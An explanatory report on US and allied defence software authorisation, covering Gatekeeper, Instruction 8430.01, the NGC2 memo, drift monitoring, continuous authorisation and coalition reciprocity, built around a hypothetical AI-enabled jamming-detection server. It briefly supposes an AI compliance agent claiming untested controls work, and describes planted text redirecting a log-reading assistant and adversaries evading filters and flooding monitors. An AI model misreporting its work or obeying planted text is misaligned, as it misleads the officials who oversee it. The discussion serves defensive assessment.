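The Defense Department announced the Software Fast Track in spring 2025. Katie Arrington, then its acting chief information officer, said suppliers would submit a software bill of materials and an outside assessment. AI tools would review them, and software that passed would get a provisional approval. The Air Force has a separate streamlined route, which began in 2019.

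The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October 2026, lets suppliers test their code before they have a contract. A supplier submits code to an isolated part of the Army's software platform, automated tools check it against the Army's standards, and the supplier learns almost at once what needs fixing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). Users currently need a military identity card, but the Army plans to admit the wider public through Login.gov, the government's general login service. It also intends to add leading AI models to combine the security reports and help decide which flaws to fix first.

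Gatekeeper lets a new supplier find out what the Army expects without knowing anyone there, which addresses part of the problem that Carroll thought earlier reforms had missed. David Wright, an Army software architect, said the aim was to make the process more accessible without lowering the security requirements.

Fast feedback could also help an attacker, who could submit malicious code, see what the tools catch, and revise the code until it passes. Adaptive attackers defeated many prompt-injection filters in much the same way. The Army could reduce the risk by limiting the number of submissions, watching for suspicious patterns, and keeping some checks secret until a supplier has a contract.

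Stanley's office is trying another shortcut, using AI agents to carry out compliance tasks and write the documents, according to GovCIO Media. How much time this could save depends on how much of the delay comes from writing. If an approval takes 18 months and people spend four of them on documents, it would still take 14 months with instant drafting.

AI-written documents may also make packages harder to judge. According to Carroll, officials who don't know a technology well tend to treat complete, familiar-looking paperwork as a sign of a careful programme. That sign becomes worthless if an AI agent can make any package look complete. An agent could also claim that a control works when nobody has tested it. Each claim should therefore link to the scan or test result behind it, and assessors should repeat a random sample of the tests.

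### Instruction 8430.01

Kirsten Davies, the Department of War's chief information officer, approved the department's instruction on 31 August 2026. It tells software teams to automate testing and security checks and run them with every code change. Authorising officials must accept the standard evidence from approved software platforms to avoid repeating assessments. Operational testers must also accept automated results if the test conditions were realistic enough.

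The instruction still requires periodic, independent cyber tests by the government. A person must review any AI-written change to functions critical for security or safety. The instruction excludes software funded from research and prototype budgets until it enters acquisition or operational use, so the rules might not apply to an experimental version of the invented server until a brigade took it into the field.

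For each AI-enabled capability, the responsible organisation must assess the risks of its particular use, define measurable performance benchmarks, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and monitor them afterwards. This improves on the AI tailoring guide, which sets no performance expectations of its own.

### What the reforms check about the model

| Reform | What it could speed up | What it checks about a model |
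|---|---|---|
| CSRMC | Reassessment and monitoring | Nothing specific to AI in the published phases |
| Software Fast Track | Review of a supplier's software | Mainly the components and the supplier's security |
| Project Gatekeeper | Security checks on code | The code that runs the model |
| AI agents for compliance | Paperwork | Nothing by themselves |
| Instruction 8430.01 | Testing and reuse of evidence | Performance against benchmarks that each organisation chooses |

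Most of these reforms speed up checks on ordinary software, so a classifier that shaped signals can fool would still pass.

Instruction 8430.01 could reveal the problem, but only if the programme chooses the right benchmark. A target of 95% accuracy on recordings from a quiet range would apparently meet the instruction's requirements. The authorising official should also require a benchmark for shaped interference, taken from the operating requirements and measured by testers who don't work for the supplier.

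The instruction also requires a record of models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". Read literally, this covers an AI tool that wrote the server's code but may not cover the 400,000 recordings that trained the classifier. The programme should record both.

### The Army's warning about its own prototype

Fast development can leave basic security undone, as the Army found with NGC2, its prototype command-and-control system. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in a memo that it should be treated as "very high risk". Chiulli judged that an enemy was likely to gain lasting, undetected access, according to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025).

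The memo said that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. The system also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed review. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

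Anduril, which led the work, called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir, one of its partners, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters in early October that the Army had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. In an earlier statement, reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), he described the memo as part of sorting and reducing the risks.

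These replies are compatible with the memo. A prototype can be dangerously open in early September and much better in October, and Palantir's answer covers only its own part of the system. If engineers could fix many of the problems in days or weeks, the Army could have dealt with those before loading the applications, with little delay. The published complaints are about access, logging and insecure code, so they don't show whether the system's AI gave good answers.

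The Army has since described stricter checks. Joseph Welch, who oversees the programme, told reporters that by August 2026 every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it entered the system. According to Axios, NGC2 then had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, and the Army had excluded suppliers that couldn't meet its security requirements. Chiulli, who warned about the rush, appears to be the Army's current acting chief information officer, Gabe Chiulli, who is promoting Gatekeeper to make the checks faster.

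### When is more testing worth the wait?

According to the U.S. Army, its secretary, Dan Driscoll, thinks moving too slowly is the biggest risk to national defence. Whether that is true for a particular system depends on the consequences of delaying it and on what further testing is likely to find.

Suppose unidentified jammers cost the invented brigade 40 hours of communications a month, and a working server would cut that to 15. Six more months of testing would then cost 6 × 25 = 150 hours. Suppose also that a serious hidden fault would cost 500 hours before the staff discovered it in use. Testing is worth the wait if the chance that there is such a fault and that the tests would find it exceeds

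150 / 500 = 30%

In peacetime, however, delay does little harm if nobody is jamming the brigade, so even a small chance of finding the fault justifies the test. The argument from wartime urgency is therefore weakest when officials use it to shorten peacetime testing.

Conditions on the approval also change the calculation. If regular hand searches would reveal the fault sooner and limit the loss to 100 hours, waiting six months would lose more hours than the fault would. The brigade should then use the server under those conditions while testing continues.

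That reasoning fails for faults that the conditions can't contain. Searching the spectrum by hand doesn't stop an intruder from moving through the server into the division's network. The programme has to finish the checks on access, logging and connections before the brigade switches the server on, even in wartime.

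## Keeping the authorisation valid after fielding

Suppose the official signs the invented server's 12-month authorisation, with its seven conditions, and the brigade fields the server. If engineers retrain the emission classifier every month, the one running at the end of the year will be about a dozen versions newer than the one the testers attacked. By then the enemy will probably have changed some of its radios and tactics, and the supplier of the log-reading assistant may have replaced its model.

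A fixed approval is poorly suited to AI-enabled software. Even between updates, the data a model processes in use can diverge from its training data, a change engineers call drift.

Some drift is easy to see. If the brigade moves from a desert to the edge of a town, its receivers pick up hundreds of phone masts, and this week's signals look different from last month's. Drift is harder to notice when enemy units start carrying the same commercial handheld radios as local civilians. The signals look exactly as they did before, and the classifier labels them "civilian" with the same confidence, but the label is now sometimes wrong. No check on the software can reveal this, so intelligence staff have to discover the change and tell the engineers.

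### What to monitor

The Department of Defense tailoring guide for AI systems gives monitoring the highest importance but sets no frequency or pass marks, which it expects the Chief Digital and AI Office and system owners to decide. It also calls for the conditions that trigger retraining to be defined before a model enters use. The invented programme might monitor the following:

| What to monitor | Emission classifier | Log-reading assistant | How it can mislead |
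|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Noise level and number of emitters at each receiver | Log lines from each device | Both change after any move |
| Outputs | Share of emitters given each label | Share of answers that advise "investigate" | One disguised jammer barely changes the totals |
| Confidence | Average score for each label | How often repeated runs disagree | A model can be confident and wrong |
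| User overrides | Corrections per 100 labels checked | Answers rejected after staff read the original logs | Staff may have stopped checking |
| Security events | Fingerprint mismatches, unexpected file changes | Attempts to use forbidden tools | An intruder may have switched off the logging |

Staff may override the classifier less often only because they are checking fewer of its labels. Suppose they correct 12 of the 280 labels they check in one week and 3 of the 60 they check in a later week. The correction rate has gone from 4.3% to 5%, so the classifier is about as good as before.

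An enemy can also attack the monitoring. The guide warns of queries and inputs that make an AI system take more resources to monitor. If a few decoy transmitters set off a drift alarm every morning, the brigade would soon learn to ignore it.

The programme also has to decide when the model stops learning, which the guide treats as a question of operational risk. The brigade's copy should probably stop learning before it reaches the field. If it kept learning from the signals it received, an enemy transmitting nearby would supply some of its training data.

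### Detecting drift without the right answers

To measure accuracy directly, engineers need to know what each emitter was, but they often find out weeks later or never. The alerts that staff check are a biased sample because they include only signals that the classifier has labelled hostile. The record of checked alerts can therefore look excellent even when the classifier is missing jammers.

Under the sixth condition of the authorisation, staff check the classifier's labels for ten transmissions a day from the brigade's own radios, for which they know the right answers, and switch the classifier off if more than two labels are wrong. If the classifier gets 95% of these right and its errors are independent, it will fail the check by chance about once every 87 days. If its accuracy falls to 80%, it will fail about one day in three. The check is therefore good at catching a damaged receiver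 or a bad update, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier recognises enemy radios.

For other signals, engineers can look for changes in the pattern of labels. Suppose the server groups together segments from the same source and detects about 200 separate emitters a day. In the first 30 days, the classifier labels an average of 8 of them "unknown", with a standard deviation of 4. The programme sets an alarm at three standard deviations above the average:

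8 + 3 × 4 = 20

If the daily counts follow a bell curve, they will exceed 20 by chance about once in 740 days. A count of 23 is therefore strong evidence that something has changed.

The alarm is slow to catch a gradual change. If the average rises to 14, the count will still exceed 20 on only about one day in 15. A running total works better. Each day the software adds the new count, subtracts 10 and resets any negative total to zero. Because 10 is slightly above the normal average, ordinary days tend to pull the total back down. The alarm sounds when the total passes 20:

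| Day | "Unknown" count | Count minus 10 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 12 | 2 | 17 |
| 6 | 17 | 7 | 24: alarm |

No single day came near the first limit, but the running total detected the change in six days. If daily counts were independent and there were no drift, it would give a false alarm about once every two and a half years. False alarms will be more common in practice because daily counts are not independent. A new phone mast, for example, raises every later day's count by one. A command post that moves every few days can't collect 30 days of counts in one place, so engineers would have to combine counts from several sites. That would increase the normal variation and make the check less sensitive.

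An alarm shows that the signals or the labels have changed, but it does not show that accuracy has fallen. Staff then have to check the receivers, ask whether the brigade has moved, and look at the recordings newly labelled "unknown".

The lack of an alarm is weaker evidence. If the classifier normally labels about 90 emitters a day "friendly", give or take 9, a jammer disguised as a friendly radio raises the count by one and nobody will notice. Drift checks can catch broad changes, but the brigade still needs direction-finding and manual searches to catch a single emitter designed to deceive.

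### Continuous authorisation

Under the traditional process, a developer had to submit a new security package before making a significant update. With continuous authorisation, the official approves the team, its tools and its automated checks, and new versions that pass the checks can go into use without a separate decision. The Defense Department set out the idea in a 2022 memorandum, which requires three competencies:

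- **Continuous monitoring** gives the official a current view of whether the security controls are working.
- **Active cyber defence** means that defenders can respond to an attack while it is happening.
- **Secure development** means building the software through an approved pipeline that runs security checks on every change.

The early examples were ordinary software. According to FedTech's *Department of Defense Seeks Speedy Software Development for Maximum Readiness* (2025), Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, introduced the approach to the service through Platform One, a shared development platform. He said teams could release software several times a day. In 2023, Marine Corps Community Services, which runs shops and family programmes, launched a similar platform that it says delivers authorised software in minutes. Both accounts come from people who built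 the platforms, but the speed is plausible because automated tools can check a web application's code and settings quickly.

The hypothetical server is a harder case because it may have no link for three days. Defenders at division can't watch it continuously, so the brigade needs people who can monitor and defend it locally.

The department had also not defined what continuous authorisation should require of an AI system when it issued the tailoring guide in July 2025. Its published criteria covered modern software development in general, and the guide left the AI criteria to later work by the chief information officer and the Chief Digital and AI Office.

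Automated tests for a model are also harder to design. Suppose a pipeline compares each new classifier with the old one on all 60 emitter types and blocks the new one if it does significantly worse on any type. If an equally good version has a 5% chance of failing on each type by luck, and the results are independent, the pipeline will block about 95% of equally good versions (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Reducing the chance to 0.1% per type would lower that to about 6%, but the programme would need many more recordings to detect a real decline.

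The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a draft from May 2026, would encourage faster replacement of models, with the goal of getting new AI systems onto the department's central platforms within 30 days of their public release. It also provides for a registry of each system's versions, performance and security status. The draft excludes platforms built for a single programme, so it would not cover the hypothetical server. A similar registry would still help the brigade, which could not otherwise tell whether a rise in "unknown" labels began with an update.

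### The Army's progress in 2026

The Army had four platforms approved for continuous authorisation in spring 2026, one at a command and three in programme offices, Leo Garciga told Federal News Network. The most successful platform had gone from two development projects at a time to 23. The process replaced an 80-page document for each system. The Army had also cut the number of officials who authorise work at network level to about seven and given commanders more authority over their own parts of the network.

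Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, said the service was close to getting Pentagon approval for an Army-wide policy, so the programme was still limited. The figures measure speed and volume, so an official judging whether quality held up would also need to know how many faults reached users before and after the change. None of Garciga's examples involved retraining a model.

### Which changes need a new decision

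A new model usually needs no new authorisation, but the guide calls for one if the system's risk posture changes. The table below applies that rule to the invented server.

| Change | Retesting | Updated package | New authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Recorded signals, new shaped signals and the brigade's own hardware | New fingerprint, source and results | Only if failures or security risks exceed the approved limits |
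| New reference data | Test questions, planted text and a check of each source | Origin and signatures | Only if the data is more sensitive or less trustworthy |
| New tool permissions | Attacks on every new action | Worst result of misusing each tool | Yes, if the assistant can change anything |
| New host | Both models on the new hardware | New host assessment; earlier model evidence can be reused | Yes, unless an existing authorisation covers that host |
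| New mission | Operational test with the new users and task | New harm ratings and fallback | Yes, if errors could do more harm |
| New threat | Attacks that imitate the new threat | New risk ranking and failure rates | Yes, if the remaining risk has risen |

The guide calls for vulnerability and code scans whenever a model is added. Under the fifth condition of the invented authorisation, the server may load only model files with listed fingerprints, so someone also has to add a new fingerprint to the list every month. The official could delegate this task to the head of the test team for versions that stay within the approved limits.

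A series of small changes can get around the rule. Suppose shaped signals got past the approved classifier in 30% of trials, and each monthly update raises that rate by 1.5 percentage points. No single update looks serious, but after 12 months the rate is 48%. Testers should therefore compare each version with the one the official approved as well as with last month's.

New threats are the easiest change to overlook, because nobody on the programme has altered anything, so nobody files a change request. For example, the risk rises as soon as the enemy captures another brigade's server. Intelligence staff should have a named person to notify, who can start the review. The House draft would require procedures for fielding systems quickly after material changes in "software, models, data, or operational context". That provision covers autonomous weapons and AI that influences decisions to use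 force, so it might apply to the classifier if the brigade used its labels to choose targets.

The official doesn't always need a whole new package to make a new decision. If the only change is that the assistant may now isolate relays, the official can reuse the evidence on the operating system and concentrate on what an attacker could do with that permission. In an emergency, the official could approve a temporary change with tighter conditions while testers finish their work.

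### Rolling back an update

Rollback means returning to an earlier approved version. The guide recommends containers, which package software with the components it needs, as one way to do this. For the invented classifier, the package should include the weights, the emitter list, the threshold for "unknown" and the software that prepares the signals. Restoring only the weights could combine an old model with a new threshold that nobody has tested with it.

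Rolling back corrects a bad update, but it doesn't help if the signals themselves have changed. The brigade can tell which has happened by running the old classifier on today's recordings. If the new version labels 23 emitters "unknown" and the old version labels only 8 of the same emitters "unknown", the update is the likely cause. If both label about 23 "unknown", the signals have probably changed, and the staff should fall back on manual methods while engineers retrain the model.

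An old version may also contain a security flaw that the update fixed, or lack a rule for a new enemy radar. The official should therefore set an expiry date for each stored version. Staff need to practise rolling back without a link, and someone at the command post needs the authority to do it at any hour.

### Reporting incidents

Other brigades may have the same fault, so a local fix is not enough. The May draft from the House Armed Services Committee would set up a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Its definition of an incident includes unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, a material loss of mission performance, and near misses that could foreseeably have done significant harm.

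Under that definition, losing a relay to a shaped signal would probably count as an incident whether officials called it a security failure or poor performance, but the staff would still have to realise what had happened.

A designated official would decide whether each report needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. In department-wide cases, use could not continue until someone confirmed that any planned fixes were in place. That is sensible for a dangerous fault, but it could leave every brigade without the classifier during a war, which might make commanders reluctant to report. To reduce that reluctance, the draft would protect people who report in good faith, including contractors, from retaliation.

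The programme is not yet law. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, and MeriTalk reported that the bill included the reporting programme. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July. On 8 December the two chambers released new versions of the bill, with differences still to settle, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). It is not clear whether the final bill will include the reporting programme.

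*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate Senate bill covering companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to report national security incidents, such as stolen model weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that they were material. A small company that adapted an open model for the brigade might fall below the threshold, so the programme should put similar deadlines in that company's contract.

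An incident report is useful only if engineers can reproduce the failure. The server should save the model's fingerprint, the input, the output, the state of the link and what the operator did. For the classifier, it should also keep the original signal recording, because the label alone won't show why the model got it wrong.

### Destroying old weights and data

A retired model can still help an enemy. Its weights may reveal which radars the army can recognise, and signals designed to fool it may also fool its successor. The guide's disposal rules therefore cover the model's data, weights, test results and containers as well as the host, and require programmes to follow the National Security Agency's manual on wiping and destroying storage devices.

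The programme first has to know where all copies of the software are. Twelve monthly versions on 20 servers could leave 240 copies, not counting those on couriers' disks, in test laboratories and on the supplier's machines. Some are worth keeping for rollback and incident investigations. A reasonable rule would be to keep the current version and one approved predecessor on each server, keep one copy of every version in a secure archive, and destroy the rest.

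Ordinary disposal may be too slow if the enemy is about to overrun the command post. Overwriting a 4-terabyte disk at 200 megabytes a second takes more than five and a half hours. If the disk is encrypted, soldiers can erase the key in seconds, much as the guide describes for data in the cloud. This protects the weights only if no copy of the key remains on the server and the model is no longer loaded in the server's memory, so testers should try to recover the weights afterwards.

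## Using one approval across services and allied networks

Suppose the invented server does well in its first year, and a Marine regiment about to deploy to a wooded northern coast asks for it, as does an allied brigade that will operate alongside the regiment. The Army official who signed the first authorisation can't accept risk for the Marines or for another country, but can pass on the evidence.

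Reciprocity means one organisation accepts another's security evidence instead of repeating the assessment. An official in the accepting organisation must still decide whether the risk is acceptable on its own network.

### What the second official needs

The Department of Defense tailoring guide for AI systems calls for a review of the test results, the authorisation package, the acquisition records, and the process and team that produced the system. The reviewer checks whether these meet the security objectives of the new use. For the invented server, the reviewer first compares fingerprints, because a year-old package may describe the first version of the emission classifier while the Army now runs the twelfth.

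The Marines also need the list of unresolved weaknesses and the seven conditions on the Army's authorisation. If the Marines' official copied the approval but dropped the manual search of the spectrum, the regiment would take on more risk than the Army accepted.

American policy already presumes that officials will accept existing results, but according to a Department of Defense memorandum, parts of the department often do not even evaluate others' evidence. Limited access to that evidence is one obstacle. In 2021 the department's Inspector General found that organisations could increase reciprocity by opening their packages to each other in eMASS, the compliance database, and by appointing staff to use it this way. A later memorandum from the deputy secretary still called for more collaboration and pointed officials to a new playbook on reusing evidence.

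Incentives are probably a bigger obstacle. Using the invented figures from earlier, assessing the host and the classifier takes 340 staff hours. If reading the Army's package takes 30 hours, reading it first saves time on average when the chance that it makes a new assessment unnecessary is above about 9% (30 / 340). But the regiment benefits from the time saved, while the official answers for any breach and has never met the Army's assessors, so repeating the work is safer for the official.

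Spot checks would make it easier to trust the package. If 10% of the Army's recorded results were wrong, repeating 20 randomly chosen tests would have an 88% chance of exposing at least one error (1 − 0.9²⁰). The official could accept the remaining results if all 20 matched the Army's records, and restart the testing if several did not.

### The same server in another theatre

| Evidence from the first brigade | Value on the northern coast | What to repeat |
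|---|---|---|
| Source, training background, fingerprints | Full, if the files match | Compare the fingerprints |
| Scans of the host | High, if the settings match | Scan again for newly published flaws |
| Test plans and test software | High | Add the local conditions |
| Attacks that fooled either model | High | Try these attacks first |
| Accuracy at labelling emitters | Low for new types and terrain | Test on recordings from the coast |
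| Assistant's resistance to planted text | Low for other languages | Plant text in the languages used nearby |
| Time to identify signals by hand | None for marines who haven't trained | Time the new staff |

A failure found in testing is more likely to recur in a new setting than a success. If a shaped signal fooled the classifier in the desert, the same weights will probably have the same weakness on the coast, although echoes may change how well the attack works. A good score in the desert is much weaker evidence of how the classifier will perform elsewhere, because the test did not include the forest, the ships' radars or the allied brigade's radios. The allied radios may be the most urgent gap, since a classifier that has never processed their signals could label them hostile.

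A classifier can produce too many false alarms in a new location even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose it meets the first brigade's limit of about 14 false alarms a day. At a busy port with three times the radio traffic, the same error rate would produce about 42 a day, which is more than the 40 alerts the staff can check, even without counting alerts for real jammers.

The log-reading assistant has a similar problem with language. Planted text changed its answer in 12% of the Army's paired logs. If the testers wrote all that text in English, that figure could be too low, because an attacker can type a username in any language and the assistant may be worse at resisting instructions in some of them.

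The regiment can build on the Army's work. If the coast has six new types of emitter and the Marines can accept a 5% failure rate on each, they need 59 independent recordings of each type with no failures, or 354 in all. Collecting the recordings might take weeks, but running them through the Army's test software would take an afternoon.

### Britain's replacement for accreditation

If the allied brigade is British, its official may not be looking for an American-style package. Britain used to rely on accreditation, in which a security specialist approved a system, often near the end of the project. A 2020 audit concluded that the Ministry of Defence's approach to security risk "does not work", according to a November ministry briefing for project teams, *Secure by Design* (2025). The ministry announced the end of accreditation in a May 2023 blog post, *Secure by Design* (2023), which said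 that projects often added security only at the end.

Secure by Design makes the project team responsible for security from the start of the project until the system's disposal. The rules in the Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design Requirements* (2023) cover networks, software and weapons. A team has to describe how the system will be used, plan its security work, manage risk continuously, choose controls, manage risks from suppliers, test, and keep the system secure in service. It must review the cyber risks at least every three months. It must fix any failure to meet the security requirements before the system handles the ministry's data.

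Cyber security assessors, who replaced the accreditors, still check independently whether teams follow the policy, but they don't issue a final approval. Logiq's *Secure By Design in 2026* (2026), a guide by a consultancy that the ministry hired to help introduce the system, describes the end product as a "Statement of Assurance". This records the security position that the person in charge has accepted, and Logiq warns that it is neither an accreditation nor a security certificate.

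An American official who asked for the British certificate would therefore get a statement instead, which might still be useful, but only with the tests behind it. The November briefing points teams to a self-assessment tracker that turns their "yes" answers into a low, medium or high confidence rating. Teams don't have to link their answers to documents, so a foreign official could not tell from a "high" rating whether anyone had tried to fool the classifier.

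It is also hard to tell how well the change has worked. The Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design* (2025), an August blog post by its director of cyber defence, reports significant progress after two years but gives no figures for how many systems had moved to the new approach or how well they withstood attack. Systems that already hold accreditation must also move to the new approach, so for some time a partner may encounter British equipment with either kind of paperwork.

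### Who accepts the risk in Britain

The senior responsible owner, who is accountable for the project, signs off its security risk and decides how much cyber risk it may carry, within the ministry's limits. An American authorising official usually works outside the project and judges many systems.

The American official has less reason to hurry than the British owner, and may be too cautious. The owner wants the project to succeed, and so has a reason to weigh a security flaw against the harm of waiting, but may be too willing to accept a risk when fixing it would delay the project. An independent assessor who can take a disagreement to someone more senior would be a useful check on the owner.

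Britain has separate rules for AI in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). The compulsory part is in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Teams must define the conditions in which an AI component will operate, set performance targets for those conditions, and show that the component meets them, with greater confidence required where a failure could do more harm. They must also decide how the system should respond to inputs it wasn't designed for, and show that it responds that way. They must report any known weakness they can't remove to the person responsible for the risk.

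American authorising officials aren't responsible for a model's performance. In Britain, JSP 936 requires the people who own the risk to judge, throughout the system's life, whether the evidence is adequate. If a shaped signal got past the hypothetical classifier, that requirement would make it harder for everyone to deny responsibility. But the directive doesn't set a pass mark, so a British team could still choose one that is easy to meet.

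Projects with greater ethical risk, which includes reliability and security risk, need more senior approval. The organisation running the project can approve minor and moderate risks. The most serious go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its top civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. AI used to deliver physical force gets special attention, so the classifier might need more senior approval if its labels started to guide artillery.

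Each major organisation in the ministry also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. When AI moves from one organisation to another, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. So even within the British ministry, one organisation's approval doesn't automatically apply in another. JSP 936 has a similar rule for civilian robots bought for military use. Teams must identify the differences between civilian and military conditions, which the ministry calls the "military delta", and test how much performance drops.

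Much of this was still an ambition when the ministry issued the directive. Its cover note, dated November 2024, describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state" because supporting tools were in development. The Defence AI Centre has since published a practitioner's handbook that covers the life cycle of an AI system, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

In May 2025 the British government also announced a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command to lead defensive cyber operations, coordinate offensive ones with the National Cyber Force, and combine the forces' expertise in electromagnetic warfare. Putting these specialists together should make it less likely that cyber testers and jamming testers each leave the shaped signal for the other to test. But the command doesn't appear in the ministry's November 2025 briefing, which leaves the decision on risk with the senior responsible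 owner.

### Joining a coalition network

The Marines and the British brigade could each approve the server and still be unable to connect their copies. The American military's connection guide, from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), describes a separate process for approving connections with "mission partners" and has an appendix on the gateways they use. A gateway limits what passes between two networks, so neither side has to trust everything on the other's network.

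Federated Mission Networking is NATO's wider framework for this, and countries outside the alliance can take part. It grew out of the network the coalition built in Afghanistan, where countries had arrived with systems that couldn't exchange data. Members now agree on technical specifications before an operation and publish them in numbered versions called spirals. A country can then bring its own full network, extend another country's, or have its staff use someone else's. Each mission has joining instructions, and members test their equipment against the specifications at exercises.

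This is further along than NATO's work on certifying AI, but the specifications deal mainly with whether systems can securely exchange things such as messages, maps and voice calls. A server could meet all of them and still send wrong labels to other systems, as long as the labels were correctly formatted.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. In February 2023 its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard that would turn the principles into practical checks, and planned to finish it that year. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 still described an alliance-wide arrangement for testing AI as something to build. A programme should therefore check what has come into force before it offers a partner a NATO certificate, and should expect each country to rely mainly on its own evidence.

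The British Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design Problem Book* (April 2025) invited companies and universities to work on problems the ministry had not solved, including how to fit Secure by Design together with partners' approaches. It also called for a way to tell British and allied commanders, in real time, whether their current risk is still within what each has agreed to accept. Such a tool would be difficult to build for the invented server, because an enemy's new radio can raise the classifier's failure rate without anyone noticing.

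Connecting two networks can also make the conditions on an authorisation ineffective. The Army's official ruled that the classifier's labels may not trigger a jammer automatically. The Marines could adopt the same rule and send a label to the British brigade, whose software could then use it to start jamming without anyone in the regiment having broken the rule. The agreement to connect the networks therefore has to include the restriction, and each label should carry the model's version, its confidence, and whether a person has checked it.

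### Shared evidence and shared weaknesses

Common standards save the most work when several countries want the same system. Suppose five countries each spend 340 hours assessing the server, for a total of 1,700. If one country does the full assessment and the other four each spend 30 hours reading it and 40 testing the server under local conditions, the total falls to 620. Each country would also know in advance what evidence the others expect, which helps when a coalition has to form in weeks.

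But the evidence can be secret. A library of recordings shows which enemy radars a country has intercepted, and perhaps from where. The British brigade may be reluctant to hand over recordings of its own radios, even though the Marines' classifier needs them to avoid labelling those radios as hostile. The ministry's problem book warns that disclosing threat models and security requirements to suppliers could help an adversary, and that export controls and commercial secrecy can stop suppliers from being open in return. Sharing with another country's forces raises much the same problems.

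One way round this is for the Marines to send the classifier to a British laboratory, which would test it on secret recordings and return only the results for each broad type of emitter. The developers would not see the recordings, so the recordings would remain useful for testing later versions. The Marines would have to trust the laboratory's work, and the British would hold a copy of the weights, so both sides would need to agree on how to protect that copy and eventually destroy it.

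If countries share the model itself, the loss of one server can expose them all. Suppose five countries each have an independent 10% chance of losing a server to the enemy during a campaign. If each uses a different classifier, an average of 0.5 countries will have their model exposed. If all five use the same one, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one server is lost and all five countries are exposed, which raises the average to about two. A shared supplier or set of training recordings can create the same kind of weakness even when the models have different names.

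Separate models also have drawbacks, because five small programmes may each have too few recordings and skilled testers to produce a good classifier. A reasonable compromise would be for coalition countries to share test methods, report formats and warnings about failures, while at least two of them keep classifiers trained on different data. When the classifiers disagree about a signal, staff have a reason to check it by hand.

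A warning that describes exactly which waveform fools the classifier would help an enemy who intercepted it. The first alert could instead tell every user to stop trusting "friendly" labels in a certain frequency band, with the waveform details sent only to the engineers who have to fix the model.
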